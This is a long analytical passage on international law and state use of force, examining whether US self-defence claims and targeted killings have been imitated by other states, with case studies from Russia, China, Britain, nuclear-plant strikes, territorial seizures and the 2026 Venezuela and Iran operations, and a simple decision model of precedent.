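The United States was partly following other governments when it adopted the phrase "unwilling or unable". France told the Security Council in 1958 that Tunisia had shown itself neither capable of keeping order on the Algerian border nor disposed to do so. In 1978 Israel's ambassador, Haim Herzog, read the Council a legal text that justified intervention where the local authorities were "either unable or unwilling" to restrain armed bands. Turkey used the phrase in a 1996 letter about Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. The United States had also used the idea before adopting the phrase, when a State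 Department lawyer defended the 1970 invasion of Cambodia with an old rule about neutral countries that fail to keep a belligerent's troops out. The lawyer conceded that precedents from before the UN Charter were not enough on their own.

The United States made the claim of self-defence against armed groups more respectable, but it did not invent the vocabulary or teach Israel, Turkey or Iran to strike across borders. Before 2001, the governments that relied on the claim most included Israel, Turkey and apartheid South Africa, and other states often condemned them. After the September 11 attacks, the UN Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence in response to terrorism, and from 2014 a group of Western democracies made the claim in writing.

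It is less clear whether this reduced protest from other states. Other governments said little against the bombing of Afghanistan in 2001, but the United States had just suffered an enormous attack. Many also tolerated the campaign in Syria, where the enemy was almost universally hated, Iraq had asked for help and the Security Council had called for action. States without those advantages still met objections. Colombia drew heavy criticism when it raided a guerrilla camp in Ecuador in 2008, and the Arab League condemned Turkey in December 2015 for using force in Iraq, although several of the League's members had joined the coalition against Islamic State. If the American claim had made cross-border strikes generally acceptable, Colombia and Turkey should have met less criticism.

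The US argument is most likely to have prompted new action among America's allies. Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands had no record like Israel's or Turkey's of striking armed groups in other countries without consent. The most revealing case is the Netherlands, whose foreign minister told parliament in June 2015 that there was now a sufficient legal basis for force in Syria. He said the facts now showed continuous attacks on Iraq directed from Syria, which had not been clear the previous September. If the cabinet meant what it said, the legal argument affected when the Netherlands was prepared to act. But these countries were joining an American-led campaign at Iraq's request. Without the "unwilling or unable" formula, some might have stayed out of Syria, or they might have found another justification, as France, Denmark and Norway did.

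## Whether US targeted killing set a precedent for Russia and China

The United States has claimed self-defence against armed groups to justify killing particular people as well as bombing camps and armies. It has often killed these people with missiles fired from drones, in countries where it was not otherwise fighting. Between 2010 and 2013, a UN investigator, a White House official and an American researcher each warned that other states would follow the US example. Enough has happened since to test parts of their warnings.

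Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, defines a targeted killing in *Study on targeted killings* (2010) as the deliberate, premeditated use of lethal force against a specific person who is not in the killer's custody. Suppose Averna fires a missile at a militia leader in Borland. For the strike to be lawful, Averna must have a right to use force in Borland and be in an armed conflict with the militia, which requires the militia to be organised and the violence to go well beyond isolated attacks. The leader must also be a fighter or be taking a direct part in the hostilities. If there is no armed conflict, human rights law lets officials kill only when nothing less will save a life, and an operation planned from the start to kill someone cannot meet that standard.

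American officials answered that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and "associated forces". Alston thought this claim was hard to defend outside Afghanistan and Iraq, because some of the supposed associates were a few individuals inspired by al-Qaeda, who could not count as a party to a war.

### What the forecasters said

Alston's warning grew firmer over time. In the study he observed that other states could apply whatever rules the United States used against al-Qaeda to armed groups of their choosing. Alston (2010), in *Statement by Professor Philip Alston, Special Rapporteur*, told the UN Human Rights Council that June that the American reading of self-defence "would cause chaos" if other states invoked it. Alston (2011), in *The CIA and Targeted Killings Beyond Borders*, predicted that American precedents would "inevitably come back to haunt the United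 States before long". He did not name the states he had in mind, saying only that their agendas would be "highly problematic".

John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, accepted part of this in an April 2012 speech, *The Ethics and Efficacy of the President's Counterterrorism Strategy* (Brennan 2012). He said that "we are establishing precedents that other nations may follow", and that not all of them would share American interests or take the same care over civilians. He named no country either. He concluded that the United States should hold itself to high standards so that it could ask others to do the same. Lawfare's *John Brennan's Speech* expected his rules to help limit other countries' use of drones. But Human Rights Watch's *US Targeted Killing Policy Disregards Human Rights Law* (2012) pointed out that Brennan had presented important limits, such as killing only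 where arrest is not feasible, as American policy rather than legal duties. A state that copied the American legal claim could leave them out.

Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made the most specific forecast. In *Reforming U.S. Drone Strike Policies* (2013), he wrote that at least a dozen other states and armed groups could have armed drones within ten years. He thought the most likely users were states with enemies just across a border. His examples were Israel striking Lebanon, Egypt or Syria; Russia striking Georgia or Azerbaijan; Turkey striking Iraq; and Saudi Arabia striking Yemen.

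These forecasts are hard to assess. Alston gave no date, Brennan said only that others "may" follow, and Zenko's ten years applied to owning armed drones, not to using them as the United States did. Zenko also chose his examples from countries that already bombed or threatened those neighbours with piloted aircraft. Turkey had been sending forces into Iraq since the 1990s, so a Turkish drone strike there would fit his forecast without showing that Turkey had learned from the United States. Zenko doubted that such states would pay for armed drones soon, since their pilots faced little danger.

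### Russia's killings and its 2006 law

Russia had begun killing its enemies before most of the American drone strikes took place. Alston's study lists the killing of the rebel commander Ibn al-Khattab in Chechnya in April 2002, allegedly by Russian forces. The first credibly reported CIA drone killing, of an al-Qaeda leader in Yemen, came that November. Chechnya is part of Russia, so Khattab's death raised no question about using force in another country.

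The Chechen separatist leader Zelimkhan Yandarbiyev was killed in Qatar in 2004. Alston, citing an article on the killing, says that Russia refused to acknowledge responsibility for killings outside Chechnya, offered no justification and would not cooperate with any investigation. In the same year Russia joined Britain, Germany, Spain and Pakistan in condemning Israel in the Security Council for killing the Hamas leader al-Rantisi.

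In the summer of 2006 the Russian parliament passed a law allowing the security services to kill alleged terrorists abroad if the president authorises it. The president needs the approval of the parliament's upper house to send regular armed forces, but can send the FSB, the domestic security service, on his own. The law's broad definition of terrorism includes an "ideology of violence". According to press reports that Alston quotes, legislators said they had in mind terrorists hiding in failed states, and insisted they were emulating Israel and the United States.

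That statement is the best evidence that the American example influenced Russia, since the people who passed the law volunteered it. But it is weak evidence that the example influenced the killings themselves. Yandarbiyev died two years before the law passed, and a legislator defending a controversial bill has good reason to say that respectable countries do the same. The American drone campaign was also small then. Zenko counts 50 targeted killing strikes away from battlefields under President George W. Bush and 350 in Obama's first four years.

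Russia did not adopt the American practice of defending such killings in law. Putin was willing to claim self-defence against terrorists, as he did when he threatened Georgia in 2002, but over killings like Yandarbiyev's, Russia made no claim that other states could accept or reject. A domestic statute is no substitute for such a claim, because a parliament cannot authorise its agents to use force in another country. Alston's account of Russian practice stops in 2010, so it cannot show whether the later expansion of American strikes emboldened Russia.

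Events have not supported Zenko's Russian example. Russia invaded Ukraine, a neighbour he had not mentioned, and Russia's legal argument for the invasion did not draw on drone strikes on terrorists.

### China and the drug trafficker

In October 2011 thirteen Chinese sailors were murdered on the Mekong River in Thailand. China blamed Naw Kham, who ran a drug trafficking gang in the region where Myanmar, Laos and Thailand meet. Liu Yuejin, head of the public security ministry's anti-drug bureau, led the hunt and described it to the state-owned newspaper Global Times in February 2013. Kao's *China considered using drone in Myanmar to kill wanted drug lord* reports that one plan was to send an unmanned aircraft carrying 20 kilograms of TNT to bomb Naw Kham's mountain hideout in Myanmar. Liu said his superiors rejected the plan because "we were ordered to catch him alive".

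China Digital Times' *Chinese Manhunt Shows Sway, or Softness* reports another explanation from Liu, that legal restraints and sovereignty decided the matter. The two explanations could both be true, but they have different implications for future cases. A government that wants to put a suspect on trial will reject a bombing whatever it thinks of the law, and might choose differently when it doesn't want a trial. China also had a practical reason to respect Myanmar's territory. Police from Myanmar, Laos and Thailand were helping with the search, according to GoKunming's *China considered Myanmar drone strike during manhunt*, and a strike inside Myanmar would have put that help at risk.

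China captured Naw Kham in April 2012 in a joint operation with Laos. Brookings' *The Global Swarm* calls it the Chinese version of the Abbottabad raid, in which American forces killed Osama bin Laden. The two operations differ in the ways that matter most for precedent, because China worked with the local government and took Naw Kham alive.

China could have found an American model for killing a drug trafficker. A US Senate committee disclosed in 2009 that the American military's target list for Afghanistan included drug lords suspected of financing the Taliban. Alston warned against going further and treating drug cartels and criminal gangs as parties to an armed conflict. Bombing the trafficker Naw Kham would have been the kind of killing Alston warned against, because there was no war to justify it, and China decided not to do it.

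The case is weak evidence against the forecast. VOA Learning English took Liu's remarks as a sign that China was seriously considering drone attacks abroad, which is a fair reading because officials got as far as choosing the explosive. One police operation against a gangster is also a poor guide to how China would respond to an armed group attacking it.

### Britain adopts the American argument

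Britain followed the United States much more closely than Russia or China did. On 21 August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old British citizen, and two companions as they drove through Syria. *Self-Defence, Pernicious Doctrines, Peremptory Norms* (O'Connell, Tams and Tladi, 2019) describes how Prime Minister David Cameron authorised the strike, although Parliament had voted to restrict British involvement in Syria's civil war. The government suspected Khan of recruiting for Islamic State and plotting attacks in Britain, and Cameron defended the killing as self-defence against a "very real threat". A few days later the United States killed another young Briton in Syria, Junaid Hussain.

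Britain had long insisted that terrorism was a matter for the police, and it tended to treat the Irish Republican Army (IRA) as a criminal organisation. When it joined a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, it recorded its understanding that terrorist acts do not amount to armed conflict. But Amnesty International accused the government of planned killings in Northern Ireland, where an elite army unit shot dead 37 IRA members between 1976 and 1992. The government denied having such a policy. In 2015, by contrast, the prime minister announced a killing and defended it as lawful.

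### Example, technology or habit

Old habit explains Russia's killings better than American example or new technology does. Russia's armed forces still had no armed drones in January 2013, according to Zenko, and its agents did not need them. Russia also kept to what Alston describes as the custom of late twentieth-century governments, denying such killings and disputing the facts if caught.

China's police had a drone they were prepared to use but chose to make an arrest, so drones alone were not enough to change China's behaviour. Technology probably mattered more in Britain. The United States usually refused to sell armed drones but made an exception for Britain, and a drone allowed Cameron to kill Khan without risking a pilot over Syria. Zenko argues that this lack of risk makes leaders readier to use force, and the United States had used drones for over 95 percent of its targeted killings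 away from battlefields since 2001. But Britain had already used armed drones in Afghanistan for some years. To use one in Syria against a man it accused of plotting attacks in Britain, it also needed a legal argument, and the United States had already made a similar one.

So the American example seems to have had more effect on what governments were willing to say than on whom they were willing to kill. But Israel openly defended targeted killing before the United States did. In the 1990s it told critics that it had no policy of killing suspects and never would, then in November 2000 it confirmed that it had one and defended it as lawful. Washington was still an occasional critic at that time, and had called Israel's 1988 killing of a Palestinian leader in Tunisia a "political assassination". The Russian legislators of 2006 named both Israel and the United States, and there is no good way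 to separate the influence of the two.

### From militants to a supreme leader

The forecasters worried mainly about strikes on suspected terrorists, and about what other countries would do. Since then, the United States and Israel have extended the practice most boldly. In 2020 the United States killed General Qasem Soleimani, a senior officer of another state. Its argument about al-Qaeda could not cover him, and its rationales shifted, so other governments had no settled legal claim to copy. The American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026 killed the country's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei.

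In 2011, Alston noted that some Americans were arguing for something like this. He quoted a former CIA lawyer who thought that killing the leaders of a regime at war with the United States might be "an appropriate policy option", but added that the US government had not endorsed the idea.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the UN that Khamenei's killing was a "grave and unprecedented breach" of the basic norms between states, according to AP's *US and Israeli attacks on Iran put further strain on international law*. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Security Council that the air strikes as a whole violated the UN Charter, and he condemned Iran's retaliation. The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, called the American actions lawful.

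The law on killing a leader depends heavily on whether a war is already under way. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, told AP that assassinating another country's head of state or government in peacetime is clearly illegal, but that in wartime a political leader who belongs to the armed forces is a combatant. The State Department's memorandum of April 2026 treated the attack as part of an existing conflict. A government that copied this argument could claim that the wartime rule applied from the start of its next campaign, and open that campaign by killing the enemy's commander-in-chief.

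### Whether silence has made the practice lawful

Araghchi and Guterres objected within two days. Governments said far less about the drone strikes of the previous two decades, and some lawyers have treated their silence as acquiescence in a wider right of self-defence. Schweiger (2019), in *'Targeted killing' and the lack of acquiescence*, tests this view against the conditions customary law sets and rejects it. She also objects to treating silence as consent when the silent governments are much weaker than the state doing the killing, and thinks scholars who do so risk helping to legitimise that state's violence.

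The history of the programme supports her. The CIA would neither confirm nor deny its strikes, so other states had no definite claim to accept. The State Department's legal adviser set out a general justification in March 2010, but Alston complained that it left out how far the armed conflict extended and who could be a target. Not every state stayed silent, either. After the first strike in Yemen, Sweden's foreign minister called it a "summary execution" and said it would be even worse if Yemen had not agreed.

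Consent also complicates the record. Zenko reports that the Pakistani army cleared the airspace for American drones, whatever its government said in public. A state that quietly lets another carry out strikes on its territory accepts those strikes without accepting that any state may strike without permission. The broader claim would matter if Russia wanted to hit Georgia.

Schweiger's case is harder to make for the years after 2012. Brennan had stated the American position openly and Britain had acted on a similar one, so other governments can no longer say they did not know what the two countries were claiming. But the disagreement at Mexico's 2021 meeting on self-defence against armed groups is evidence against treating their silence as consent.

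## Evidence on whether contested uses of force are imitated

It is hard to tell which targeted killings would have happened without the American example, and most claims of imitation have the same problem. Outsiders mostly have to rely on a government's public statements.

### How much a citation proves

A government that was going to act anyway will also cite whatever helps. Some invented numbers show how little a citation then proves.

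Suppose that 200 of 1,000 contested uses of force, or 20 percent, are imitations. Suppose also that states cite the earlier example in 90 percent of the imitations, and in 80 percent of the other cases because it embarrasses their critics. The example is then cited in 180 imitations and 640 other cases. Imitations make up 22 percent of those 820 cases, so knowing that a state cited the example raises the estimated chance of imitation by two percentage points.

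The change is small because the two rates, 90 and 80 percent, are close. To raise an estimate from 20 percent to 50, evidence would have to be four times as common among imitators as among non-imitators. A citation can even be evidence against imitation, because an imitator may prefer not to mention the example, as Borland might with Averna's raid. If only 60 percent of imitators cited the example, and 80 percent of non-imitators did, a citation would lower the estimate from 20 percent to 16.

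Nobody knows how often states cite earlier uses of force without imitating them, and the rate surely differs between countries. Russia plausibly does this often. Its leaders cited Western interventions when discussing Russia's own actions in Georgia, Crimea and Ukraine, often while calling the Western interventions illegal.

### What better evidence looks like

Internal records would be much more useful. Historians might find cabinet minutes showing that ministers shelved a plan, saw another state carry out a similar one with few repercussions, and then revived their own. If such minutes existed for 40 percent of imitators and 5 percent of other states, finding them would raise the estimated probability of imitation from 20 percent to 67 percent. Governments rarely release such records within a generation, so in the meantime researchers have to rely on the order of events, on attacks that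 states planned but did not carry out, and on states that had the same motive but no example to follow.

The history of attacks on nuclear plants offers some of each. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, lists plans that governments dropped as well as strikes that they made. These are some of the cases since 1960:

| Date | Attacker and target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
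| Early 1960s | United States, China | Considered, not carried out |
| 1967 | Egypt, Israel | Planned, not carried out |
| 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Considered, not carried out |
| 1970s | Soviet Union, South Africa | Considered; Washington did not agree to help |
| 1980 | Iran, Iraq's Osirak reactor | Minor damage |
| 1981 | Israel, Osirak | Reactor destroyed |
| 1982 to 1987 | India, Pakistan's Kahuta plant | Planned several times, not carried out |
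| 1984 | Pakistan, India | Considered, not carried out |
| From 1984 | Iraq, Iran's Bushehr plant | Several raids during their war |
| 1991 | South Korea, North Korea | Considered, not carried out |
| 1994 | United States, North Korea | Considered, not carried out |
| 2007 | Israel, Syria's al-Kibar reactor | Heavy damage |

Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor months before Israel did, but this does not show that Israel copied Iran, because Israel had the idea first. In 1977 Israel had approached Iran about attacking Iraq's nuclear sites together. Iran was not interested until Iraq invaded it in September 1980, and it then bombed the reactor within days.

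India's plans to attack Kahuta are a better candidate for imitation. According to Fuhrmann, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi considered an attack in 1982, the year after Israel destroyed Osirak, and both she and her son Rajiv wanted to carry it out jointly with Israel. The timing and the choice of partner both fit, since Israel had just shown that it could carry out such an attack. But India also had good reason of its own to worry about a Pakistani bomb. Indian documents from before the Osirak strike in June 1981 could help to show whether India was imitating Israel. If officials were already planning to attack Kahuta, Osirak at most encouraged them. If they had ruled out an attack and then changed their minds that summer, the case for imitation would be strong.

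The earlier rows are the comparison group. The United States, Egypt and the Soviet Union all considered bombing a rival's nuclear plants before Osirak, when the main examples were Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War. They evidently did not need a peacetime precedent to consider it. Osirak also did not set off a run of similar raids. Israel carried out both of the raids that Fuhrmann describes as coming out of the blue.

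States friendly to Iraq did not retaliate for Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor either. Libya hoped to strike Israel's Dimona reactor and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union for help, but neither showed much interest.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes in the statistics

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) looked for patterns across all cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Including abandoned plans was a good decision, because a study of completed strikes alone would miss the governments that had a motive to attack but held back.

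Fuhrmann and Kreps found attacks and serious plans to attack more likely where the two states had already fought each other, where the country building the programme was highly autocratic, and where the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. The estimated effect of earlier violent conflict was 2.845, nearly three times its standard error of about 1.006, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figure, which confirms the arithmetic but not the choice of cases or the model.

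All three factors concern the attacker and its target, not an earlier strike by a third state. India and Pakistan had fought several wars, so one would expect India to plan an attack on Kahuta even without the Osirak strike. That weakens the case that India was imitating Osirak but does not rule it out, because a state with a strong motive may still need an example to convince it that a raid would work.

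Fuhrmann and Kreps also report that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. If condemnation has little effect on such decisions, seeing another state escape it should not change many of them either. A government might still learn practical things from a successful raid, such as how few aircraft it takes. Researchers could use the same data to test for imitation by checking whether states with similar enemies became more likely to plan attacks in the years after another state's strike. With so few cases, though, the answer would be very uncertain.

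### Seizures of territory

The ban on force also forbids conquest, which has been attempted in many more cases. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) collected more comprehensive data on these attempts and disagreed with earlier researchers. They had concluded that a norm of territorial integrity, the shared expectation that states will not take each other's land, made conquest decline sharply after 1945 and almost end after 1975.

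Attempts to take over whole countries did become rare, but attempts to seize part of one remained far more common than earlier scholars had thought. Before 1945, governments seeking conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war, a move called a *fait accompli*. They have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where the owner was less likely to fight. Altman infers that states avoid acts likely to start a war, rather than border changes as such, and that the new data undermine most of the evidence for the norm's effect.

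Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was the kind of large conquest that Altman had described as rare. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), his later book *Taking Territory* still holds that large conquests have waned while small, targeted seizures have persisted.

These findings matter for one common theory of imitation, in which a powerful state breaks a rule, the rule weakens, and states that the rule had restrained are then free to act. If the territorial norm never kept many states from making small seizures, weakening it should not lead to many more seizures. But Altman's data fit another theory quite well, in which governments learn from each other's successes. Governments in different regions moved towards the same low-risk technique over the same decades, and they might have learned it this way.

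States that seize land in similar ways might also have arrived at the tactic separately. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that neither material value nor ethnic ties can explain most of these seizures, and that states often take a piece of land to be seen taking it. They suspect that career incentives within armed forces are often the underlying cause. Ambitious officers in two countries could then produce very similar land grabs without knowing about each other's.

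### Whether a disputed rule decays

Scholars of international relations have directly studied how rules weaken, though mostly through case studies. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann 2013) argues that the effect of a dispute over a rule depends on what is disputed. Disputes over whether a rule applies to a situation, and what it requires there, are normal because nobody can foresee every case, and they tend to make the rule more precise. If states instead keep disputing whether the rule deserves to be obeyed at all, they eventually stop describing violations as violations, violations spread, and the rule decays.

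Their two examples are the responsibility to protect and the international ban on whaling. States argued mainly over how to apply the responsibility to protect, and this strengthened the principle. The argument over whaling moved from how to apply the ban to whether it was legitimate.

By this standard, most of governments' justifications for contested uses of force are fairly harmless to the ban. Russia's appeals to self-defence over Georgia and Ukraine, and the American appeal over Iran, were all arguments about how the ban applies. But Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect constant non-compliance to destroy a rule over time, whatever the violators say, because states lose confidence that others feel bound by it.

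Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, used six illustrative cases to examine why some challenged rules disappear while others only narrow. They argue that a challenge succeeds if the challengers are stronger than the defenders, and that the result then depends on how precise the rule is and how stable its circumstances are. A precise rule disappears when circumstances are changing, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague rule in stable circumstances survives with a narrower scope. "Armed attack" is a vague term, so on this theory powerful challengers would more probably widen the exceptions to the ban on force than abolish it, at least while the international order remains stable.

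Panke and Petersohn argued in 2012, according to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's summary, that rules erode when violations go unpunished. Most warnings about precedent rest on a similar fear. One of their cases was the norm against mercenaries, which they thought had died. *Why norms rarely die* disputes this and similar verdicts on the rules against torture, unrestricted submarine warfare and the use of force. It argues that compliance rises and falls and that states reinterpret rules or add exceptions without abandoning them. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) attributes such disagreements partly to differences in what scholars measure.

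*Norm Contestation & Robustness* (Prins, 2021), a master's thesis, uses mainly UN documents to compare the ban on force in the five years before Russia annexed Crimea with the five years from 2014. Prins found that Russia had mostly disputed how the ban applied. States' belief in the rule then grew stronger, while its influence on their behaviour weakened by a similar amount, so her overall rating stayed at "moderately high". The study is small and covers one case, and the theory had predicted that the rule would get stronger. If she is right, the weaker influence on behaviour is roughly what imitation would produce, but it is also what would happen if several governments acquired reasons to fight in the same few years.

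### Contagion measured by votes

In *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, Dothan, Kovac and Spruk directly study how non-compliance spreads. They start from the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who expects the other to leave does better to catch a hare alone. They argue that a state surrounded by lawbreakers similarly loses by keeping the law, and that breaking it is therefore contagious.

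They matched 188 General Assembly resolutions on violations of international law between 1946 and 2023 with 23,405 votes by individual countries. They then examined whether a government is more likely to support such a resolution when its institutions differ from the violator's on measures such as the rule of law and degree of democracy.

But a government that votes for a resolution may still break the law, for example by condemning one invasion and launching another. Similar governments may also vote alike because they share allies. No study seems to have directly tested, with statistics, whether one state's contested use of force makes another's more likely in a way that separates copying from shared motives. The evidence therefore doesn't establish either that states imitate each other or that they don't.

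### Venezuela, January 2026

Two American operations at the start of 2026 prompted predictions that can serve as a rough test of whether such acts are imitated. On 3 January, in Operation Absolute Resolve, the United States attacked targets in Venezuela, captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to face trial.

In *Illegality without Consequences*, Khachatryan sets out how American officials explained the operation. They said they were acting against a designated terrorist organisation, and appealed to national interests and the collective self-defence of other states. According to press reports, the Justice Department argued in a classified memorandum that some drug cartels posed an imminent threat to Americans. Officials also presented the operation as law enforcement, and relied on a 1989 Justice Department opinion that the president has no constitutional duty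 to comply with the UN Charter.

Khachatryan rejects all of this. He writes that drug trafficking has never counted as an armed attack, and that the link between traffickers and Venezuela's government made the argument weaker still. A state may not carry out arrests in another country without that country's consent, and a serving head of state is immune from foreign arrest. An internal legal opinion cannot excuse a treaty breach. He cites Israel's 1960 abduction of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina. The Security Council upheld Argentina's complaint in principle, despite Eichmann's crimes, and warned against repeating such acts.

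President Trump then said that the United States would "run the country" until a transition, and that American companies would restart Venezuela's oil production. Less than two months later the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader.

### What people predicted

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called the strikes on Venezuela "a dangerous precedent". Geoffrey Robertson, a British barrister and former president of the UN war crimes court in Sierra Leone, told The Guardian that the most obvious consequence was that "China will take the opportunity to invade Taiwan" (quoted in Malay Mail, 2026). He thought this was the best time for China to do it, "bolstered by the precedent" of Venezuela.

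Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force the new normal* (2026) warned that the campaign against Iran and the killing of Ayatollah Ali Khamenei set precedents for others who wanted to use force without regard for the law. David Crane, the American founding prosecutor of the Special Court for Sierra Leone, wrote in an analysis quoted by AP that the two operations were normalising unilateral force.

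Most of these warnings don't specify a state or a date, so no event could prove them wrong. In a more careful forecast, Khachatryan expects the damage to build up slowly as American objections to other countries' wars persuade fewer people. That could happen without any state imitating a contested use of force.

Robertson's prediction deserves the most attention because events could prove it wrong. But Taiwan is a poor test of imitation. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would probably call an invasion an internal matter, outside the ban on force, so it would not need an American argument about drug cartels. Its military preparations also began before the raid on Caracas. An image released on 30 December 2025, four days before the raid, and printed by Malay Mail shows Chinese ground forces in live-fire drills aimed at waters south of the island.

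### Nine months later

By early October 2026 China had not invaded Taiwan. When the attack on Iran began, Chatham House was describing China's response to the American standoff with Iran as diplomatic restraint. Russia's conduct is not a clear test of imitation. Its war with Ukraine began in 2022, before the United States struck Venezuela, so further Russian attacks on Ukraine would continue an existing war.

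How much nine months without an invasion should count against the forecast depends on what the forecaster was claiming. Suppose again that one initially gives the forecast a 20 percent chance of being right, and that without the American example the chance of an invasion in any nine months is 2 percent. If the forecast means that the example raised this to 50 percent, the absence of an invasion lowers one's belief in the forecast from 20 percent to about 11 percent. Robertson's wording suggests an effect that large, so the absence of an invasion does count against his forecast.

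A more modest forecaster might say that the example doubled the risk, from 2 percent to 4. Nine quiet months would lower confidence in this claim only from 20 percent to 19.7. Lowering it to 11 percent would take about 25 years without an invasion, and by then few people would expect Caracas to be influencing anyone. A short period without imitation can therefore refute the dramatic predictions, but it is almost no evidence against the modest ones. A careful government should still worry about those, because doubling the risk of a war over Taiwan would be a very serious harm.

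The wait is also short compared with the time military planning takes. India repeatedly made plans to strike Kahuta during the five years after Osirak but never did, so a historian who knew only of public events would have recorded no imitation. Governments that no forecaster mentioned may have similar plans now.

Forecasters tend to name China and Russia as likely imitators because both have obvious targets. Those targets make an attack by either country more likely even without a precedent, which makes it harder to attribute to imitation. Stronger evidence would be a country with no old claim or earlier plan seizing a neighbour's president under a criminal indictment a year or two after the Caracas operation. Even then, the precedent might have influenced only the country's choice of method and not its decision to act. The Crimean authorities copied a method in this way when they modelled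 their declaration of independence on Kosovo's.

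## When fear of setting a precedent stops a state from striking

A government considering a strike has to guess whether other states will imitate it, because it could take years to find out, and weigh that risk against what the strike would gain. It also has to separate that risk from the more obvious one that the victim will retaliate.

### A simple decision rule

Suppose Averna is again considering a raid on Borland's chemical plant. Let B be the raid's net benefit, meaning what Averna gains from destroying the plant minus the cost of the operation, before anyone responds. Let L be what Averna would lose if somebody later attacked one of its own plants. Borland's wish to strike back raises the chance of such an attack by r. Averna's example, which Borland or any other state might follow, raises it by q. The raid is worth making only if

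B > (r × L) + (q × L)

If Borland cannot retaliate, r is zero, so precedent alone deters Averna only when q × L is larger than B.

Say the raid is worth $10 billion to Averna, and an attack on its own plant would cost it $100 billion. The raid would raise the chance of that attack by 30 percentage points because it would anger Borland, and by another 2 because of the precedent it would set. The expected cost is therefore $30 billion from retaliation and $2 billion from precedent. Together these exceed the raid's value, so Averna holds back. Its defence minister tells parliament that bombing chemical plants would set a dangerous precedent for a country that has so many chemical plants itself.

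The minister's statement is true, but precedent had almost no effect on the decision. If Borland could not retaliate, the expected cost would fall to $2 billion and Averna would bomb the plant. Averna would still hold back if Borland could retaliate but nobody would ever copy the raid, because the expected cost would be $30 billion. With these numbers, the risk of setting a precedent changes the decision only if the raid is worth between $30 billion and $32 billion.

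The two costs are easy to confuse because both come from an attack on Averna's plants. A minister may also prefer to talk about precedent, since admitting fear of Borland's missiles looks weak. To tell which cost matters, one can ask whether Averna would still worry if Borland could not strike back, and whether it expects trouble from states that the raid did not harm.

### When the example costs more

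Setting an example exposes Averna to a large loss L only if it has valuable plants that a rival can reach. L covers only Averna's own losses, so if another state copies the raid against a third country, Averna loses little unless that country is an ally.

How long Averna's plants stay exposed matters too. Suppose the example adds half a percentage point to the chance of an attack each year. If Averna moves its plants underground in four years, q is about 2 points. If they stay in the open for 25 years, q is nearly 12 points and q × L is almost $12 billion, more than the raid is worth. This treats a loss in 25 years as being as bad as a loss tomorrow, which a government facing an election may not do.

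The value of q also depends on why Averna's rivals are not already attacking it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a rival called Cordia wants to bomb an Avernan plant, is able to, and refrains only because of the rule against it. If Averna's raid has a one in ten chance of ending that restraint, q is 10 percent of 20 percent, or 2 percentage points. The raid makes no difference if Cordia is deterred by Averna's air defences or was going to attack anyway. Altman's work on land seizures suggests that states try harder to avoid starting wars than to avoid breaking the rule, which is a reason to expect that few rivals are held back by the rule alone.

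With several such rivals the risks accumulate. Five Cordias, each adding about 2 points, would bring q to nearly 10.

### Restraint as a repeated game

Game theorists have a standard explanation of how rivals can restrain themselves without a court or police force. Two states that meet only once may each do best by striking, but if they expect to face each other year after year, a state that strikes today can lose the other's restraint in every later year.

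Suppose Averna gets 2 units more from a year in which it strikes and Borland holds back than from a year of mutual restraint, and 2 units less from a year in which both strike. Borland holds back until Averna strikes, then strikes every year. Averna values next year at a fraction d of this year, the year after at d², and so on. If it strikes now, it gains 2 this year and loses 2 in each later year, losses it values today at 2d + 2d² + 2d³ + … = 2d/(1 − d). The loss exceeds the gain whenever d is above one half. When d is 0.9, the loss is 18, nine times the gain.

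This is a good argument for restraint, but it is mostly about retaliation, because Borland is both the victim and the state that punishes. For precedent to play a part, other states have to respond as well. States plainly do not all stop holding back towards each other as soon as they see one breach, since the ban on force has outlasted a great many. If they did, any breach would be ruinous. But if each breach loosens the restraint of only a few states, q is small.

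The argument also assumes that Borland can still strike after the raid and knows who carried it out. A raid that cripples Borland removes the punishment, and a covert raid may do the same. Even when both assumptions hold, restraint is only one possible outcome. A state that expects the others to break the rule does better to break it too, as in the stag hunt that Dothan and colleagues used to model lawbreaking. Repeated interaction can make restraint worthwhile, but it does not guarantee that rivals will settle on it.

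### Cuba, 1962

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the US Navy would stop ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba, where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. His officials called this a "quarantine", because a blockade implied a state of war. It was still a use of force, and the obvious justification was self-defence under Article 51.

In an interview for WGBH's television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, explained why his office avoided that argument. If Soviet missiles in Cuba were an armed attack on the United States, he asked, "what about our missiles in Turkey or Italy"? The Soviet Union could have claimed the same right to use force against those. His office relied instead on the regional body, the Organization of American States (OAS), which it said could authorise force in situations short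 of an armed attack.

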